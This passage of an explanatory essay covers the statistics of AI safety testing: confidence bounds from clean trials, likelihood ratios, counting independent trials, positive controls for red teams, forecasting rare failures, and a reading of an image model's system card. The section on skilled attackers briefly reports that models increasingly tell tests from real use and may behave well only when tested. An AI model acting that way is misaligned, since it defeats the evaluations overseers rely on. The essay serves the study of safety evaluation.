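| 520 | 0.57% | 23 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 4 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 400,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 4,000 |
| 12 billion | 1 in 4 billion | 1 |

Showing that fewer than one picture in a million is a violation takes about 3 million clean pictures, which OpenAI's tools make in less than eight minutes. Judging them is harder, because a judge that wrongly flags one harmless picture in a thousand would leave people about 3,000 to check, and a judge that misses violations could make a bad result look clean. Showing that failures happen no more than once a week would take 12 billion clean trials, which is three weeks of everything the tools produce.

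When a test finds failures, statisticians use the Clopper-Pearson interval, of which the rule of three is a special case. One failure in 520 trials raises the upper limit from 0.57 to about 0.9 percent. The interval also has a lower limit, which is always zero for a clean test. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when harm is rare, getting a lower limit above zero takes a very large number of samples.

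### How often an unsafe system passes

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ also gives the chance that a system with failure rate p will pass a test of n trials. Kaur calls this the probability of false certification. A system that fails once in a thousand trials on average has a 59.4 percent chance of completing 520 trials without a failure. The largest of the eight benchmarks Kaur examined has 2,100 questions, and the same system would have a 12.2 percent chance of passing it. Lowering the chance to 5 percent takes 2,995 trials. For a system that fails once in a hundred trials, 299 are enough.

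A team has to decide what failure rate would be unacceptable before it can decide how many trials to run. Five hundred trials may be plenty for cartoon violence in a product for adults. For sexual pictures of real people, a developer may consider one failure in a thousand far too many, and 500 trials will probably produce no failures at that rate.

### How far a result should move a belief

A buyer or regulator often wants to know which of two descriptions of a system to believe. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one over the other:

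likelihood ratio = probability of the result at the higher failure rate / probability of the result at the lower failure rate

For a clean result, the likelihood ratio is ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))ⁿ, where p₁ is the higher failure rate, p₀ is the lower one, and n is the number of independent attempts. Multiplying the odds of the higher rate against the lower one before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

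Suppose a buyer thinks an image editor is equally likely to fail once in 1,000 edits or once in 2,000. A run of 520 clean edits is 0.77 times as likely at the higher failure rate as at the lower one, so the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50 to about 43 percent. If the two rates were 1 percent and 0.5 percent, the ratio would be 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate would fall to about 7 percent.

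Kaur derives the required likelihood ratio from how bad each kind of error would be. If a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds, it should require a ratio of 0.01 or less. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1 percent from one of 0.5 percent at that threshold takes 915 clean trials. Rates ten times lower take 9,204, and rates a hundred times lower take 92,097.

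Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the largest feasible benchmark and concludes that, for very rare harms, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. That ceiling is an assumption, and a company that makes billions of images could go well beyond it with a good enough automated judge. But the number of trials needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure, so even such a company would eventually reach its limit.

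The likelihood ratio also lets us compare a clean result with a single failure. The table gives the ratio for each result after 520 trials. Values below 1 favour the lower failure rate, and values above 1 favour the higher one.

| Failure rates compared | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

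When harm is rare, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. At the lowest rates in the table, a failure nearly doubles the odds that the higher rate is the true one, while a clean result barely changes them. The clean result becomes the stronger evidence when harm is more common, and Kaur uses this to argue that critics have gone too far in dismissing benchmarks.

The argument is fair, but the comparison at 1 percent is easy to misread. In 520 trials, a system that fails 1 percent of the time should fail about five times, and one that fails 0.5 percent should fail two or three times, so a single failure would also favor the lower rate. When the lower rate is half the higher, a clean result is stronger evidence for the lower rate than a single failure is for the higher one only if the higher rate is between about 0.13 and 0.27 percent.

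These comparisons all concern rates. One failure refutes the claim that a system never produces a certain picture, but a test that finds no failures can't establish it.

### What counts as one trial

All these formulas need a count of independent trials. Prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so 520 of them may contain much less information than 520 unrelated prompts. A standard correction from survey research divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ measures how similar results are within a template, with 0 for unrelated and 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent prompts with ten to a template, and about 153 with 25 to a template.

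The correction is approximate. It is also hard to apply to a clean test, because a team estimates ρ from the pattern of failures, and a clean test has none. The team would have to take ρ from an earlier test or assume a cautious value.

When a tester adapts to the system's answers, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. Someone who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has made one attempt. A second trial needs another tester, or another random seed for an automated attacker, and must carry over nothing from the first.

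The choice of unit can greatly change what a clean result shows. Suppose the six testers of the imaginary image editor found no failures in their 5,400 edits. If the edits were independent, the failure rate would be below 0.06 percent with 95 percent confidence. If each tester worked alone and followed up on earlier results, there were only six independent trials, and the limit is 39 percent. This limit applies to the share of such testers who would find a failure in ten working days, rather than the share of edits that fail. If that share were 39 percent, a group of six would still have a 5 percent chance of finding nothing.

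Published results don't always make clear whether they count prompts or responses. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a language model from 2023. The company tested 328 prompts, and for four of them it found a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That puts the share of such prompts between 0.33 and 3.09 percent. But the company drew five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, and did not report how many were harmful. Readers therefore can't use the card to calculate the share of harmful responses, even though responses are what users receive.

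A team testing an image generator can try 520 prompts once each, or 52 prompts with ten random seeds each. If the prompts are a random sample of use, trying each one once is the better way to put an upper bound on the overall failure rate, but it is a poor way to find out what a persistent user could get by repeating a request.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested how repeating a request affects five language models, using 313 harmful text requests. When they took only the most likely answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent of the requests and Qwen to 63.9 percent.

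False alarms by the automated judge may account for some of this. Over that many attempts, even a judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers would flag about 63 percent of requests at least once.

### From tested inputs to real ones

A team could run 3 million independent trials without a failure and still know nothing about how often the system will fail in use. For example, an image editor might fail on every request that includes an uploaded photograph and on no others. If only one test input in a billion includes a photograph, 3 million trials will almost certainly produce no failures. The editor will still fail on 90 percent of customers' requests if 90 percent of those requests include a photograph.

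Kaur gives the general form of this counterexample. No matter how many clean trials a team runs, the system could have a flaw confined to inputs that are extremely rare in the test and extremely common in use. A team therefore can't use a clean result on one distribution of inputs to limit the failure rate on another, unless it also assumes something about how the two are related.

A team could assume that no input is more than ten times as likely in use as in the test. The failure rate in use is then at most ten times the rate in the test, so 520 clean trials would give a limit of 5.7 percent. The team could instead assume that its adversarial prompts are harder for the system than ordinary requests, in which case the system should fail less often in use than in the test. This is plausible for the kinds of typed requests the team tried, but it gives no reason for confidence about channels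 or kinds of requests the team left out.

Kaur compared two text benchmarks with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On one measure of similarity in wording, prompts within the benchmarks scored 0.18 against one another but only 0.057 against the real requests, which is good evidence that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use. They might still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

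The random sample of real sessions described earlier avoids much of this difficulty, at least for the period it comes from, and it contains the wordings people actually choose. Whether the system is also safe under other wordings matters more when use changes, and attackers change their wording whenever a system refuses them.

Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewrites of a request could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, even when nobody intended an attack. Kaur recommends that developers report results for reworded versions of each prompt and for attack families they held back from training.

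### Skilled attackers and positive controls

Red teamers can object that this arithmetic assumes they choose prompts at random. A skilled attacker may find in an afternoon a failure that random sampling would miss in a million trials. If so, an afternoon in which that attacker finds nothing should be much stronger evidence than a few hundred clean random prompts.

Kaur agrees, on one condition. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe system, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio for *n* clean campaigns is

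((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ

If q₁ is 90 percent and q₀ is 10 percent, one clean campaign gives a likelihood ratio of 1/9. A benchmark designed to distinguish a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000 would need about 4,400 clean prompts to give the same ratio. But some attackers are good enough to get a forbidden output from almost any system, which makes q₀ high too. If q₀ is 85 percent and q₁ is still 90 percent, even five clean campaigns are weaker evidence than one was when q₀ was 10 percent. If both probabilities are 90 percent, a clean campaign gives no evidence about which kind of system the attacker faced.

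Kaur's percentages are hypothetical, chosen to illustrate the formula. They show why a high attack success rate is not enough to make an attacker's failures informative. The attacker also has to fail more often against acceptable systems than against unsafe ones.

To measure q₁, a team needs a positive control, which is a system it knows has the flaw. An image team could have testers attack an old version of its generator that produced a certain kind of forbidden picture, without telling them which version they have. If the testers usually miss the flaw there, their failure to find it in the new version is only weak evidence that it is absent. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

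A control also needs enough trials. If testers break it in nine campaigns out of ten, their true success rate could plausibly be as low as 55 percent. With q₀ at 10 percent, a clean campaign would only halve the odds that the new system is unsafe, whereas a true success rate of 90 percent would cut them to a ninth. Estimating q₀ is even harder, because it requires a system that the team already knows to be acceptable.

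The flaw may also be easier to find in the control than in the system under test. Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could escape detection before release. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass a campaign that would have exposed the flaw in the control.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

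A team can learn more from a clean test by measuring how close each input came to causing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used such measurements to predict failures that a small test would miss. It estimated each query's probability of producing a forbidden output, which may be above zero even if the model refuses every time a tester tries the query. Larger sets of queries tend to contain worse ones, and the paper found that the highest probabilities rise fairly regularly as the set grows.

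In a test of 1,000 queries, the risk from the worst query is roughly the level that one query in 1,000 reaches, and the risk from the tenth worst is roughly the level that one in 100 reaches. Suppose the tenth worst succeeds one time in a million (10⁻⁶) and the worst one time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has then shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, over a tenfold step in rarity. If that trend continues, the exponent will be about −2.7 for the worst query in 10,000 and −1.8 for the worst in 100,000, which is a success rate of about one in 60.

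Jones and colleagues do the same thing with a line through the ten highest results. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log p), and assume that for high scores

log(share of queries above the score) = a × score + b

They estimate *a* and *b* from the test and extend the line to larger numbers of queries.

To check the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small subsets to predict the worst query in much larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 percent did. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

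In the worked example, a margin of a factor of ten would put the worst query's success rate anywhere from one in 600 to one in six. That range is wide, but it would still be much more useful to a developer than knowing only that the test was clean.

The forecast assumes that test queries and real-world queries come from the same distribution. A random sample can meet that assumption and still be too small to include a rare but dangerous kind of input, as *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains. In the paper's example, one prompt in a hundred million gets a chat model to comply with a forbidden request. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred. A trend fitted to the other prompts would not reveal them.

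Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The method's forecast for the worst prompt was too low in all eleven language models they tested. They propose training models so that their worst failures follow the trend more closely. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

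Measuring small probabilities normally takes many samples, but Angell and colleagues offer a way to use fewer. They alter a copy of the model so that it produces harmful answers more often, collect its answers, and weight each harmful one according to how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would include no harmful ones about 95 percent of the time.

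All these experiments used language models or, in one case, a simple simulated world. An image team could estimate a prompt's probability of producing a forbidden picture from the share of random seeds that produce one. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the worst prompts for an image generator follow the same trend.

### Reading the ChatGPT Images 2.5 results

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 reports results for the same adversarial prompts on two new models, Sunburst and Flare, and on the earlier Images 2.0. The table gives the results as percentages of all prompts.

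| Outcome | Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe picture | 77.0 | 79.4 | 75.2 |
| Blocked | 21.9 | 19.2 | 23.1 |
| Unsafe picture shown | 1.09 | 1.41 | 1.64 |

The new models produced safe pictures significantly more often than Images 2.0 and were blocked significantly less often, in the statistical sense. The differences in how often the models showed unsafe pictures were not statistically significant. The card is therefore good evidence that the new models handle these prompts differently, but weak evidence that they show fewer unsafe pictures.

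The versions may still differ in safety. Detecting a difference between two systems usually takes more trials than setting a limit for one. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 4,670 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. OpenAI could use fewer because it ran the same prompts on every model, but the fall from 1.64 to 1.09 percent is proportionally smaller, which raises the number needed.

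OpenAI's 1.09 percent figure applies only to its fixed set of adversarial prompts, which it warns do not represent ordinary traffic. It therefore cannot be multiplied by 4 billion images a week to estimate that 44 million forbidden images reach users. The rate in ordinary use is presumably much lower, but it cannot be calculated from the card, which gives no assumption linking the two rates.

The only clean results in the card are for extremism, where neither new model showed an unsafe picture, while Images 2.0 showed one for 2.56 percent of prompts. The card does not give the number of prompts. Such omissions are common. In nine documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and trials.

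The card reports 84.6 percent safe and 15.4 percent blocked for both new models, and 76.9, 20.5 and 2.56 percent for the three outcomes with Images 2.0. These percentages match counts of 33 and 6, and of 30, 8 and 1, out of 39 prompts, so the test probably used 39 extremism prompts or a multiple of 39, though this is an inference and not a figure from OpenAI. If 39 independent prompts produce no failures, the true failure rate on prompts of this kind could still be as high as 7.4 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 78 prompts, the limit would be 3.8 percent.

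Images 2.0 can serve as a rough positive control. If it failed on one prompt in 39, a new model with the same failure rate would have no failures on 39 prompts 36 percent of the time. A result of zero failures is therefore only slight evidence of improvement. Both new models had zero failures, but they were tested on the same prompts, so the second result adds less evidence than a test on new prompts would have.

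OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for Images 2.6, so all these results describe an earlier version.
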